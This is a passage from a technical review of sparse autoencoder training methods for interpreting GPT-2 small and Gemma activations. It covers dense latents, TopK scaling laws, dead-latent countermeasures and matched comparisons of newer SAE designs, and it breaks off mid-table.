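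Sun and colleagues' main experiment tests whether dense latents come from the activations or from the training procedure. They first trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model roughly twenty times the size of GPT-2 small, and identified the latents that fired on over 10% of tokens. They then deleted the part of the model's activations lying in those latents' directions and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of latents that were not dense. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents after the first deletion but many after the control. Longer training did not remove dense latents either, as their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

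When Nanda tried to get rid of the ultra-rare latents by ruling out their shared direction, a new cluster formed around another direction, as one would expect if training produces the cluster. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, the dense latents did not come back, so they must come largely from the activations.

This does not settle the disagreement about the pairs. Gao and colleagues call the second latent of a pair a symptom of failure, but they do not claim that the dense direction is spurious. If the second latent exists only to correct the first, deleting the direction would remove the need for both, and the retrained SAE would look just as it does in the experiment. A more direct test would be to count how often the two latents fire on the same token, since they must fire together to cancel but on different tokens to represent the two signs of one quantity.

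Sun and colleagues found some evidence that pairs of latents take turns firing in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. In their examples, the active latent switches when the text changes topic, such as from facts about a casino to the search for a buyer. When they pushed the model's activations towards one latent in a pair, its continuation often moved to the matching topic. The same latents matched different topics in another text, so they may mark which idea the text is currently discussing rather than represent fixed ideas.

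Sun and colleagues sort other dense latents by function. Some track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or context, others affect how uncertain the model's next prediction is, and a group near the output promotes tokens that begin with a particular letter. The position latents closely resemble the two densest latents in GPT-2 small, so those two are the strongest evidence that dense latents are real features of that model. But Sun and colleagues studied only Gemma 2 2B for this classification, and they have explained fewer than half of its dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Nobody has done the retraining experiment or the classification on GPT-2 small, so it is still unclear whether its first-token and repetition pairs are real features.

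### When the whole dictionary turns dense

A dictionary can have a handful of dense latents and thousands of sparse ones, but a large $k$ may change how the whole dictionary works. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE could learn the $k$ directions along which the activations vary most and use them on nearly every token, much as principal component analysis does. With $k = 32$ this would reconstruct poorly, because 32 fixed directions can't cover a 768-dimensional space. As $k$ approaches 768, this solution becomes competitive, and the latents no longer need to specialise.

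To detect this, they take the 768 densest latents, average their densities and divide by L0:

$$D = \frac{1}{L_0}\cdot\frac{1}{768}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{768 densest}} p_j .$$

$D$ equals $1/n$ if all $n$ latents fire equally often, and $1/768$ if only the 768 densest latents fire. The second value is about 170 times the first with 131,072 latents but less than three times the first with 2,048, so a change from sparse to dense use is easier to see in the larger autoencoder.

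In the GPT-2 small SAEs, dense solutions begin to appear around $k = 256$ and are clear at $k = 512$. Gao and colleagues describe the SAE with 2,048 latents and $k = 256$ as perhaps an intermediate case. High density is partly unavoidable in a dictionary that narrow, because the average latent has to fire on an eighth of all tokens at $k = 256$ and a quarter at $k = 512$, whatever it learns. Both exceed the 10% that Sun and colleagues use as their threshold for a dense latent. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the mean density at $k = 512$ is only 0.4%, so training, rather than the dictionary's size, concentrates the firing in a few hundred latents.

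Gao and colleagues report that latents at $k = 512$ are noticeably harder to interpret, and that removing one no longer affects only a few of the model's predictions. Several of the trends that relate reconstruction error to $k$ also bend at this point, and adding more latents reduces the error much less than it does at lower $k$. Bloom's dictionaries have at most 71 active latents per token, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs with 20 to 200, both well below 512.

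## The 2024 OpenAI sweep: reconstruction against sparsity and width in GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence on how reconstruction in GPT-2 small depends on sparsity and width comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs with 2,048 to about 2 million latents and $k$ up to 512. Stevens's *Training SAEs*, a page of practical advice last updated in November 2025, lists their paper as one of the two best references. OpenAI ran some of the experiments only on GPT-4, and the captions of two important plots don't name the model, so using the paper for GPT-2 small takes some care.

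### Inputs and training

GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each attention layer reads it. Gao and colleagues take the vector at layer 8 just after this step, in the form that the next attention layer receives. If $h$ is the vector and $\bar h$ the average of its 768 elements, the SAE's input is

$$x = \frac{h - \bar h\,\mathbf{1}}{\lVert h - \bar h\,\mathbf{1}\rVert_2}.$$

Every input therefore has length one, and the SAE only has to reproduce its direction. The denominator of the normalised MSE simplifies to $1 - \lVert \bar x \rVert_2^2$, where $\bar x$ is the average input. The more similar the inputs are, the smaller this denominator is and the higher the normalised MSE for a given raw error.

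The text is split into contexts of 64 tokens, and each training step uses 131,072 tokens, or 2,048 contexts. Earlier groups had used a few thousand tokens per step. The larger batch lets many processors share the work and does not seem to harm the results. In GPT-2 small, SAEs trained with different batch sizes converge to about the same error if the other settings suit the batch size. Batch size matters much more when training stops before convergence.

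Gao and colleagues keep the learning rate constant because several schedules for lowering it did not consistently help. They also keep a running average of the weights, which makes the result slightly less sensitive to the learning rate.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also tests two smaller design choices on a GPT-2 small SAE with 131,072 latents and $k = 32$. A TopK SAE doesn't need dictionary directions of length one, because it has no L1 penalty that could be lowered by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Resetting the directions to length one after every step still lowered the error slightly. Adding an encoder bias for each latent did not change the final error, though training was a little slower without it.

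### How tied initialisation and the auxiliary loss keep latents alive

In a TopK SAE, a latent can die even with a positive value, because $k$ other latents always have larger ones. Like a dead ReLU latent, it then gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. Wide dictionaries are especially prone to this problem. With 2 million latents and $k = 32$, the average latent fires about twice per batch of 131,072 tokens, so a latent that fires only somewhat less often than average can go several batches without an update.

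In tied initialisation, Gao and colleagues draw a random dictionary direction for each latent and start its encoder pointing the same way. The two directions then train separately. Matching them at the start probably helps because a latent with an unrelated encoder fires on activations that have nothing to do with the direction it adds to the reconstruction, so at first it mostly adds error. A tied latent fires when the activation already points partly along its dictionary direction, so its contribution is useful from the first step. Tied initialisation also substantially lowered the reconstruction error in the SAE with 131,072 latents.

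The auxiliary loss, which Gao and colleagues call AuxK, deals with latents that die later:

1. The training code counts how many tokens have passed since each latent last fired, and flags it as dead after 10 million, or about 76 batches.
2. On each token, the live latents produce the usual reconstruction $\hat x$, which leaves an error $e = x - \hat x$.
3. The code picks the 512 dead latents with the largest encoder values on that token and uses them to build a reconstruction $\hat e$ of the error.
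4. It adds $\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat e\rVert_2^2$ to the main loss.

A dead latent fires again once its value ranks among the top $k$ on some token. Its count then resets to zero, and the main loss trains it again. Unlike ghost gradients, AuxK uses the latents' ordinary encoder values, which are already computed for the main reconstruction, so it adds only about 10% to training compute.

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small SAEs with about 2 million latents, up to 90% of which died without countermeasures. With one or both countermeasures, the number of dead latents generally declined after an early spike. Across their experiments, AuxK left almost no dead latents by the end of training.

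Dead latents affect any curve of error against width. An SAE with 2 million latents, 90% of them dead, uses only about 200,000 but is plotted at 2 million. Without countermeasures, the share of dead latents grows with width, so the curve flattens even when a wider dictionary could have reconstructed the activations better.

### Comparing TopK with ReLU, ProLU and Gated SAEs

Gao and colleagues compare TopK with the standard ReLU SAE and with two designs meant to avoid the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. A Gated SAE, the design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, decides which latents are active separately from estimating how large their values should be. ProLU, which Glen Taggart proposed for SAEs in 2024, gives each latent a threshold $\theta$:

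$$J_\theta(v) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

ProLU passes even a value just above its threshold $\theta$ at full size, whereas a ReLU with a negative bias subtracts the threshold from every value it passes. Gradient descent cannot train $\theta$ directly, because a small change in the threshold usually doesn't change the output. Taggart proposed two approximate gradients, and Gao and colleagues tried both. One treats the function as a ReLU, and the other is a straight-through estimator, which uses an artificial slope at the jump.

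With 32,768 latents, TopK reaches a lower normalised MSE than ReLU or ProLU at the same L0, and about the same as Gated. A second plot fixes L0 at 128 and varies the dictionary width. As width increases, the error falls more steeply for TopK than for ReLU, so TopK's advantage grows.

These are the two plots whose captions don't name the model, and they probably show results for GPT-4. Both have errors of about 0.4 to 0.6. A plot that Gao and colleagues label as GPT-4 covers the same range at L0 = 128, while the matching plot for GPT-2 small runs from about 0.06 to 0.3. Their formula fitted to GPT-4 SAEs (described below) also predicts 0.39 for 32,768 latents and $k = 128$. They state that every result either looked similar on both models or came from only one of them, but we can't tell from this which case applies here.

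The clearest comparison on GPT-2 small uses SAEs with 131,072 latents and measures how much the language model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. The increase is on the order of 0.1, and TopK has the best trade-off between this increase and L0, ahead of Gated, ReLU and ProLU.

Gao and colleagues then hold L0 at 128 and plot the increase in loss against the normalised MSE. For each method, the two follow a clean power law as the width changes. TopK's line is lower than the others, so at the same squared error its reconstructions harm GPT-2 small's predictions less. Comparing the methods by squared error alone would therefore understate TopK's advantage.

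There is also some evidence about squared error in GPT-2 small. The experiment that froze the active latents and re-estimated their values gave errors of around 0.1, which fits GPT-2 small much better than GPT-4. TopK has lower error than ReLU there too, even after the values are re-estimated.

### How carefully the baselines were tuned

The position of a frontier depends on how hard the experimenter searched for good settings. Gao and colleagues searched these settings for the GPT-2 small baselines:

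| Method | Learning rates | Sparsity penalties λ | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4, from 0.00005 to 0.0004 | 5, from 0.0017 to 0.017 | 8 passes over 6.4 billion |
| Gated | 3, from 0.000025 to 0.0001 | 5, from 0.001 to 0.02 | 6 passes over 6.4 billion |
| ProLU | 3, from 0.000025 to 0.0001 | 6, from 0.0005 to 0.02 | 6 passes over 6.4 billion |

The ReLU SAEs were trained on about 51 billion tokens and the others on about 38 billion, compared with 300 million in Bloom's runs. The baselines did not use AuxK, but resampling their dead latents four times during training left them with about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer. Dead latents therefore can't explain why TopK did better.

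The learning rates for Gated SAEs are more doubtful. Conmy, one of the inventors of the method, has written that his group used 0.0003 for all its Gated experiments, three times the highest rate in OpenAI's search. His group used other models and much smaller batches, so the best rate may well differ, but larger batches usually allow higher learning rates. Gao and colleagues also show a sweep for TopK that runs from 0.0001, the highest rate they tried for Gated, to about 0.0032. If Gated SAEs do best at a rate above 0.0001, the comparison puts them at a disadvantage.

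With the straight-through estimator, every ProLU SAE on GPT-2 small had an L0 below 25, even with a small penalty. The comparison at L0 = 128 is therefore weak evidence about this version of ProLU, because interpolation cannot estimate values that far outside the range of the trained SAEs.

TopK's lead over ReLU looks solid, given the wider search, the longer training and the gap that remains after correcting for shrinkage. Its lead over Gated in GPT-2 small is less certain because it is based on the downstream loss at one width and on a search that may have missed the best learning rate.

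### Stopping at a compute budget or at convergence

The first of the two stopping rules that Gao and colleagues use, training to a fixed compute budget $C$, gives an error curve $L(C)$. For GPT-4, with $C$ as a fraction of the compute that went into training GPT-4 itself, they fit

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}.$$

Ten times the compute reduces the second term by about 18%. The smallest SAEs do not follow the trend.

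Researchers use the same rule to train language models, where they care about the predictions rather than how the network produces them. But they train an SAE to obtain its latents, and a wider dictionary may lower the error only because it loosens the bottleneck. Gao and colleagues therefore call the rule "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs.

The second rule, $L(N)$, is to train each SAE until its error has almost stopped falling. This estimates the best reconstruction the training method can reach at a given width. It keeps undertrained wide SAEs from distorting the curve, although the bottleneck problem remains. It also takes a lot of compute, because wider SAEs need more tokens to converge. OpenAI didn't have enough compute to finish training its 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE this way, and Gao and colleagues suggest that practical training should stop somewhere between the two rules.

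The best learning rate for training to convergence is about four times lower than the best rate for training within a compute budget. The highest rate at which an SAE converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 2,048 latents to 131,072 lowers that limit by a factor of eight. A single learning rate for all widths will be too high for the widest SAEs or needlessly low for the narrowest.

### A joint law for width and sparsity

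To describe all their converged SAEs at once, Gao and colleagues fit the normalised MSE with a function of $n$ and $k$:

$$L(n,k) = \exp\big(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n\big) + \exp\big(\zeta + \eta \ln k\big).$$

With the coefficients that they print, the law becomes

$$L(n,k) = \exp\big(-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n\big) + \exp\big(-1.32 - 0.085\ln k\big).$$

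These numbers come from GPT-4 SAEs and do not apply to GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues kept all six values when they published the paper in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, a survey from the same year, presents the power law as a property of TopK SAEs in general. The form of the equation may carry over, but not the numbers.

The formula is easier to read for a fixed $k$, when it becomes an ordinary power law in the width plus a constant:

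$$L = A_k\, n^{\,\beta_n + \gamma \ln k} + E_k .$$

$E_k$ is the irreducible loss, the part of the error that greater width does not remove. The table gives what the GPT-4 coefficients imply.

| $k$ | Exponent of $n$ | Irreducible loss $E_k$ | Error at $n$ = 32,768 | Error at $n$ = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 64 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 128 | −0.22 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

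In the first row, making the dictionary four times wider cuts the width-dependent part of the error by about 20%, from 0.28 to 0.22. The total error falls by only about 12%, because 0.20 of it does not depend on width. Using four times as many active latents at the original width lowers the error more, from 0.47 to 0.39, but reduces sparsity.

Because the interaction coefficient $\gamma$ is negative, extra width helps more when $k$ is larger. Extra active latents also help more in a wider dictionary, so the sparsity-reconstruction frontier slopes down more steeply for a wide SAE than for a narrow one on logarithmic axes. Ignoring the irreducible loss, the slope is $\beta_k + \gamma \ln n$, which is −0.18 with 32,768 latents and −0.23 with 131,072. The size of a method's advantage may therefore differ between combinations of width and sparsity.

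Errors for GPT-2 small are much lower than the GPT-4 errors in the table. At L0 = 128, the plotted errors for GPT-2 small run from about 0.06 to 0.3, compared with 0.34 to 0.39 for GPT-4 in the last row. Gao and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family at $k = 32$. Larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the width increased.

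### The width exponent in GPT-2 small and the irreducible loss

For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues give a width exponent of about −0.26. At that exponent, doubling the number of latents would reduce the error by about 16%, and a tenfold increase would reduce it by about 45%. If the fit includes an irreducible loss, these percentages apply only to the error above it. The individual fits behind this kind of exponent are noisy because the search over learning rates was coarse, so the second decimal is not very reliable.

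To find out how the curve would look if there were nothing to learn, they trained SAEs with $k = 32$ on random Gaussian vectors of the same length, 768. The exponent was −0.04. Even on pure noise a wider dictionary reconstructs a little better, since it offers more directions to choose from, but doubling the width lowers the error by less than 3%. The much steeper slope in GPT-2 small means that its activations have structure which additional latents can capture. (It does not mean that each latent is meaningful.)

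Gao and colleagues' fits improved substantially when they added a constant for irreducible loss, which they hadn't expected to need. A language model has irreducible loss because nobody can predict text perfectly, but an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, and an infinitely wide one could reproduce it perfectly.

Their proposed explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including some pure noise. Suppose the error had two parts,

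$$L = a\,n^{-0.26} + b\,n^{-0.04},$$

the first from structured components and the second from noise. Between 2,048 and 131,072 latents, the first part would fall by 66% and the second by only 15%. Over that range the second part looks almost like a constant, and a fit with an added constant would report it as irreducible, even though it would vanish at an infinite width.

The noise experiment shows that this could happen, but not that GPT-2 small's activations contain such noise. A limit in the SAE itself could produce a similar floor. When Gao and colleagues re-estimated the values of the active latents in trained TopK SAEs without changing the dictionary, the error fell noticeably, so the encoder's estimates account for part of the error. Nobody has shown whether that part shrinks as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues say they do not fully understand the term. The constant is best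 read as describing the widths they tested, not as a fixed share of the activation that no SAE can represent.

### Why the law fails as *k* approaches 768

With 768 active latents, a dictionary of 1,536 can reproduce any activation exactly. It has two latents for each of 768 perpendicular directions, one for positive values and one for negative, and a token needs at most one latent from each pair. Adding more latents cannot improve reconstruction because the error is already zero.

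The joint law cannot describe this. It is a sum of two exponentials, so it never reaches zero, and with a negative $\gamma$ it predicts that width matters more as $k$ rises. In GPT-2 small, width starts to matter less as $k$ rises well before $k = 768$, at about the point where the dictionaries become dense. Gao and colleagues therefore restrict the law to small $k$. For GPT-2 small, values from 32 to 128 seem safe.

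### Layer and token position

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs at other layers of GPT-2 small, including a set with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$. The normalised MSE is lowest in the early layers, rises through most of the network and drops again at the end. Bloom's SAEs had shown much the same pattern, but their L0 varied from layer to layer because he kept the sparsity penalty fixed. The TopK SAEs have a fixed $k$ and inputs of length one, so neither varying L0 nor growing activations can explain the pattern. Later activations therefore seem harder to reconstruct from a given number of latents, except in the last layers.

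When the reconstruction replaces the activation, GPT-2 small's loss increases more with each later layer, including the last ones, where the squared error improves. The power law between squared error and loss thus holds for SAEs at one layer and one L0, and it can't be used to convert an error at layer 4 into a loss at layer 11. Early tests also gave qualitatively worse results on the last layer than on layer 8, which is another reason the study used layer 8 as its standard.

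For the vectors that attention and MLP layers add to the residual stream, the error instead peaks around layer 6, and for attention it falls sharply at the final layer.

Later tokens in a context are harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues suspect that the residual stream carries more features once the model has read more text. An average over 64-token contexts leaves out the later positions, so the same SAE would probably have a higher average error on longer contexts.

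The first token is an extreme case. Across most layers of GPT-2 small, its residual stream vector is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens, and its normalised MSE is exceptionally low. If one component dominates these first-token vectors, they are nearly identical once scaled to length one, and very few latents are enough to reconstruct them.

However, replacing the first token's activation with its reconstruction harms the model's predictions more than doing so at other positions. Earlier research, which Gao and colleagues cite, found that attention heads attend to such oversized activations when no other token is useful to attend to. The huge component would then matter mainly for later tokens, which attend to the first one, and an error in it could worsen predictions throughout the context. In the very early layers and the final layer, where the first token's vector has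 a more normal length, its reconstruction error and effect on the loss are also closer to those of other tokens.

### Changing *k* after training

Gao and colleagues changed the number of active latents in trained SAEs to $k'$ to test whether the SAEs had learned a progressive code, in which the first few terms give a rough copy of the input and each further term improves it. They left the experiment out of the ICLR version.

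A TopK SAE is progressive only up to about the $k$ it was trained with, probably because the main loss doesn't train the values of lower-ranked latents. With $k = 32$, for example, the 50th-ranked latent on a token contributes nothing to that token's reconstruction. Raising $k'$, the number of latents kept at test time, to 64 adds 32 such untrained values to every token's reconstruction. This worsens the language model's loss less than it worsens the squared error.

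One remedy is to train with the loss $\mathcal{L}(k) + \mathcal{L}(4k)/8$, which also penalises the error of a reconstruction from the $4k$ largest latents, with one eighth of the weight. This version, which Gao and colleagues call Multi-TopK, stays progressive for all values of $k'$, but its error at $k$ is slightly higher.

The OpenAI researchers also replaced the TopK rule after training with a fixed threshold, so that some tokens could use more latents than others. For an ordinary TopK SAE, the threshold does as well as changing $k'$ when the average L0 is below the training value, but worse when it is above. For Multi-TopK, the two curves are nearly identical. The threshold gave no clear advantage, even though forcing the same number of latents on every token looks wasteful. But these SAEs learned their dictionaries with a fixed number of latents per token, and one trained with a variable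 number from the start might still benefit.

Each ReLU SAE is progressive until it has used all its positive latents. Training one with a weak L1 penalty and then keeping only its largest latents sometimes works better than training with a penalty strong enough to give the same L0. This makes sense because a weaker penalty shrinks the surviving values less. A frontier drawn from ReLU SAEs without this truncation can therefore lie above the lowest error those same SAEs can reach, and truncation may close part of their gap to TopK without retraining.

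## Other training methods on GPT-2-scale models, 2024 to 2026

Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced BatchTopK in July 2024. It lets the number of active latents vary between tokens from the start of training, whereas Gao and colleagues let it vary only after training. BatchTopK pools the values of all latents on all $B$ tokens in a training batch and keeps the $Bk$ largest, rather than the $k$ largest on each token. L0 still averages $k$, but one token may have 60 active latents and another 10.

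Choi and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 small with the same auxiliary loss for dead latents. They tried three widths and three values of L0, and the two methods explained the same variance to two decimals in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, BatchTopK reached 0.90 and TopK 0.89. On Pythia-160M the two never differed by more than 0.01, about as much as the results varied between random seeds. Sharing the budget of active latents across a batch therefore improves variance explained very little at this scale.

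### Mutual Choice and Feature Choice

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed nearly the same rule at about the same time under the name Mutual Choice. A second method, Feature Choice, has each latent pick its tokens. The latent with rank $i$ in order of density fires on the $m_i$ tokens in the batch where its value is largest, with

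$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}.$$

This is a Zipf law, which also describes how word frequencies fall with rank. Ayonrinde fitted the densities of an already trained SAE and obtained $\alpha \approx 1.0$ and $\beta \approx 6.8$ for activations of GPT-2 small's size. Giving every latent the same number of tokens instead lowered the loss recovered by more than 10%.

Ayonrinde's experiments used layer 6 of GPT-2 small, contexts of 64 tokens and widths from 3,072 to 24,576. At equal sparsity, Mutual Choice and Feature Choice SAEs both recovered more of the language model's loss than ReLU and TopK SAEs did. The methods differed in more than their selection rules. The Mutual Choice SAEs had an extra auxiliary loss, and the Feature Choice SAEs were Mutual Choice SAEs with further fine-tuning. Training was short, at 10,000 steps of 1,536 tokens (about 15 million tokens), and Ayonrinde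 did not search extensively for good settings. Choi and colleagues found almost no difference between BatchTopK and TopK when both had the same auxiliary loss, so the extra loss may explain part of Ayonrinde's gain. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different layers and error measures.

Ayonrinde also reports that Feature Choice SAEs have no dead latents. This follows from the rule, which makes every latent fire whether or not it is useful. TopK SAEs with about 6,000 latents had no dead ones either, so dead latents can't explain their lower score.

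The extra auxiliary loss targets "dying" latents, defined as those among the rarest 25% that fire less than 60% as often as the Zipf law predicts. Ayonrinde fitted the law to one of OpenAI's published SAEs and found a close match ($R^2 = 0.98$), except among the rarest latents, which fired less than predicted. But those latents may be healthy, because any distribution of log densities that falls away on the left, as a normal distribution does, has fewer firings among its rarest latents than a Zipf law predicts. The histograms of Gao and colleagues look roughly normal, whereas under a Zipf law with exponent 1 they would keep rising towards the left and then stop abruptly.

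### Switch SAEs

A TopK SAE's decoder only has to handle $k$ latents, but its encoder must compute a value for every latent before it can rank them. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce this cost by splitting the dictionary among $N$ smaller TopK SAEs, called experts. A small router gives each expert a probability $p_i(x)$ and sends the activation only to the most probable one, $i^*$. The output is

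$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}},$$

where $E_{i^*}$ is the chosen expert's reconstruction. Multiplying by the probability lets the reconstruction error train the router. An additional loss term encourages the router to send similar numbers of activations to all experts.

Mudide and colleagues trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with about 820 million tokens of OpenWebText and L0 from 8 to 128. They compared Switch SAEs with ReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs of 24,576 latents in two ways:

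- **Equal compute per activation.** Each of 2, 4 or 8 experts has 24,576 latents. The Switch SAEs had lower squared error and recovered more loss than all three baselines, and adding experts improved both further.
- **Equal width.** The 24,576 latents are divided among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts. The Switch SAEs did worse than TopK on both measures but mostly better than Gated and ReLU, with up to 128 times less compute per activation.

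In a separate comparison at $k = 32$, Switch SAEs often matched TopK's squared error with about a tenth of the training compute. In the equal-width results, TopK also outperformed Gated over most of the range, in both squared error and loss recovered. OpenAI's evidence that TopK outperforms Gated on GPT-2 small came mainly from downstream loss.

The gain at equal compute requires more memory. With eight experts, the autoencoder has 196,608 latents and about 300 million weights, more than twice as many as GPT-2 small.

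Making a dictionary eight times wider normally lets the code carry more information, roughly 96 more bits per token at $k = 32$. In a Switch SAE, all active latents must come from the same expert, so eight experts add only the three bits needed to identify the expert. This added capacity therefore explains little of the improvement, which must come mostly from using separate dictionaries for different kinds of activation.

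The same count helps explain the loss at equal width. With 16 experts, each active latent is one of 1,536 options instead of 24,576, which is four bits fewer. At $k = 32$, the code loses about 128 bits and regains four from the choice of expert. Duplication also wastes some capacity, because features in different experts sometimes occur together, and several experts then need their own copy. Mudide and colleagues found that 5 to 10% of latents in Switch SAEs had a dictionary direction with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another latent's, compared with none in TopK SAEs. At $k = 32$, the gap between Switch and TopK narrowed as the width increased.

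Switch SAEs do best at low L0. Mudide and colleagues suggest this may be because the frequent features most useful for reconstruction belong to the same cluster. Expert size could also matter. Each of the 128 experts has 192 latents, which span at most 192 of the 768 dimensions, so activating more of them soon stops helping.

### Aligned training

In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, the dot product of a latent's encoder and dictionary directions was close to 1 for ordinary latents and scattered around zero for ultra-rare ones. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report two such groups in every modern SAE design they examined. Their training method makes the dot product equal 1 for every latent.

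A single latent with encoder direction $w$, dictionary direction $u$ and no bias shows why 1 is the right value. If the activation is $x = au$ with $a > 0$, the latent's value is $a\,(w\cdot u)$ and the reconstruction is $a\,(w\cdot u)\,u$, which equals $x$ only if $w \cdot u = 1$.

Aligned training builds the constraint into the encoder. For each latent it trains a free vector $v_j$ and computes

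$$w_j = v_j + \frac{1 - v_j\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_j\rVert^2}\,u_j .$$

Taking the dot product with $u_j$ gives $v_j\cdot u_j + 1 - v_j\cdot u_j = 1$. The correction changes only the part of the encoder along the dictionary direction and leaves the perpendicular part free. The method adds no setting to tune. It resembles the tied initialisation of Gao and colleagues, but keeps the encoder and dictionary directions linked throughout training.

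Brzozowski and Chung trained ReLU SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 50 million tokens from the Pile for each. Aligned training gave a better trade-off than standard training between sparsity and both variance explained and loss recovered, at all three widths and all four sparsity penalties they tried. For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, they showed an improvement on Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model, but only in part of the L0 range.

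Much of the gain for ReLU SAEs could come from keeping latents alive. At 4,000 latents, about 20% were dead under standard training and almost none under aligned training. The constraint does not guarantee this experimental result, although Brzozowski and Chung say that it removes dead latents "structurally". The encoder biases are still free, and a sufficiently negative bias can silence any latent.

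The baseline may also have been unusually weak. Choi and colleagues trained standard ReLU SAEs on the next layer of Pythia-160M with ten times as many tokens, and their SAEs with 3,072 latents had at most about one dead latent. Aligned training would have less room to improve on a baseline like that. Brzozowski and Chung also trained on 500 million tokens and still got better reconstruction than the published checkpoints from *SAEBench*, which suggests that the gain isn't only due to short training.

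### Choosing latents by matching pursuit or optimisation

The methods so far compute all the latents' values in one pass through the encoder. MP-SAE, a 2026 design by Costa and colleagues, replaces the single pass with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks latents one at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation (less the offset) as the residual $r$.
2. Find the latent whose dictionary direction $u_j$ has the largest dot product with $r$.
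3. Add $(u_j\cdot r)\,u_j$ to the reconstruction and subtract it from the residual.
4. Repeat until enough latents are active.

Since $u_j$ has length one, each step reduces the squared error by $(u_j\cdot r)^2$. Step 2 therefore makes the largest reduction possible with one more latent. A TopK encoder ranks all latents before subtracting anything, so it can use two places on latents with overlapping directions.

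Choi and colleagues' ConSDL optimises the code for each activation separately, running 30 to 50 steps of a standard algorithm for L1 problems and then refitting to correct for shrinkage. A similarity penalty pushes apart nearly identical dictionary directions that are active on the same token. ConSDL is designed mainly to make dictionaries from different training runs agree, with low reconstruction error as a secondary goal.

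Both the refitting and the similarity penalty matter. Choi and colleagues removed them in turn from SAEs with 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, adjusting λ to keep L0 between 108 and 133. With neither, 9,767 latents were dead and the SAE explained only 0.69 of the variance. Refitting alone raised this to 0.92 with no dead latents, but left 3,191 near-duplicates. Adding the similarity penalty raised it to 0.93 and eliminated the near-duplicates. Training the dictionary on shrunken values therefore did far more harm than one would expect from the shrinkage alone.

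Choi and colleagues also used synthetic data to test how much error a one-pass encoder leaves. They froze the dictionary of a trained TopK SAE with 3,072 latents, then optimised the latent values for each input, keeping 60 latents active. This raised the variance explained from 0.81 to 0.92. The procedure helped less when the dictionary was poor. An SAE with about 12,000 latents had not recovered the true dictionary, and its variance explained rose only from 0.40 to 0.42.

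### The matched comparison on GPT-2 small in 2026

Choi and colleagues compared seven methods on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, in contexts of 1,024 tokens. They ran each setting with three random seeds, which determined the starting weights and the order of the text. They used 20 million tokens for evaluation.

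The table gives the variance explained at an L0 of about 32, 64 and 128, in that order.

| Method | 3,072 latents (4×) | 6,144 latents (8×) | 12,288 latents (16×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.87, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.87, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.86, 0.91, 0.93 |
| TopK | 0.89, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.94, 0.95 |
| BatchTopK | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.94, 0.95 |
| Matryoshka | 0.88, 0.91, 0.93 | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.93, 0.95 |
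| iSAE | 0.89, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.93, 0.95 |
| ConSDL | 0.90, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.90, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.90, 0.93, 0.94 |
| MP-SAE | 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 |

Apart from MP-SAE, the methods give similar results. The TopK row is also an independent check on the OpenAI sweep. At an L0 of 32, TopK's normalised MSE falls from 0.11 to 0.08 as the width quadruples, a width exponent of about −0.23. Because the MSEs are rounded to two decimals, the exponent could be anywhere from about −0.15 to −0.31. That range includes the −0.26 of Gao and colleagues but is too wide to confirm it precisely.

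The two remaining designs have little effect on reconstruction. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activation from nested subsets of its dictionary, so that the first latents are useful without the rest. Its variance explained is about 0.01 lower than that of a TopK SAE.

iSAE keeps the $k$ values that are largest in absolute size, with their signs, so one latent can do the work of an opposed pair. It also has a penalty that discourages different codes from giving nearly the same reconstruction. If opposed pairs wasted many places in a TopK code, signed latents ought to reconstruct better, but iSAE never beats TopK in the table. The extra penalty may hide some of the benefit.

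Near an L0 of 32, the methods differ much more in how many latents they waste:

| Method | Dead latents at 4×, 8×, 16× | Duplicated latents at 4×, 8×, 16× |
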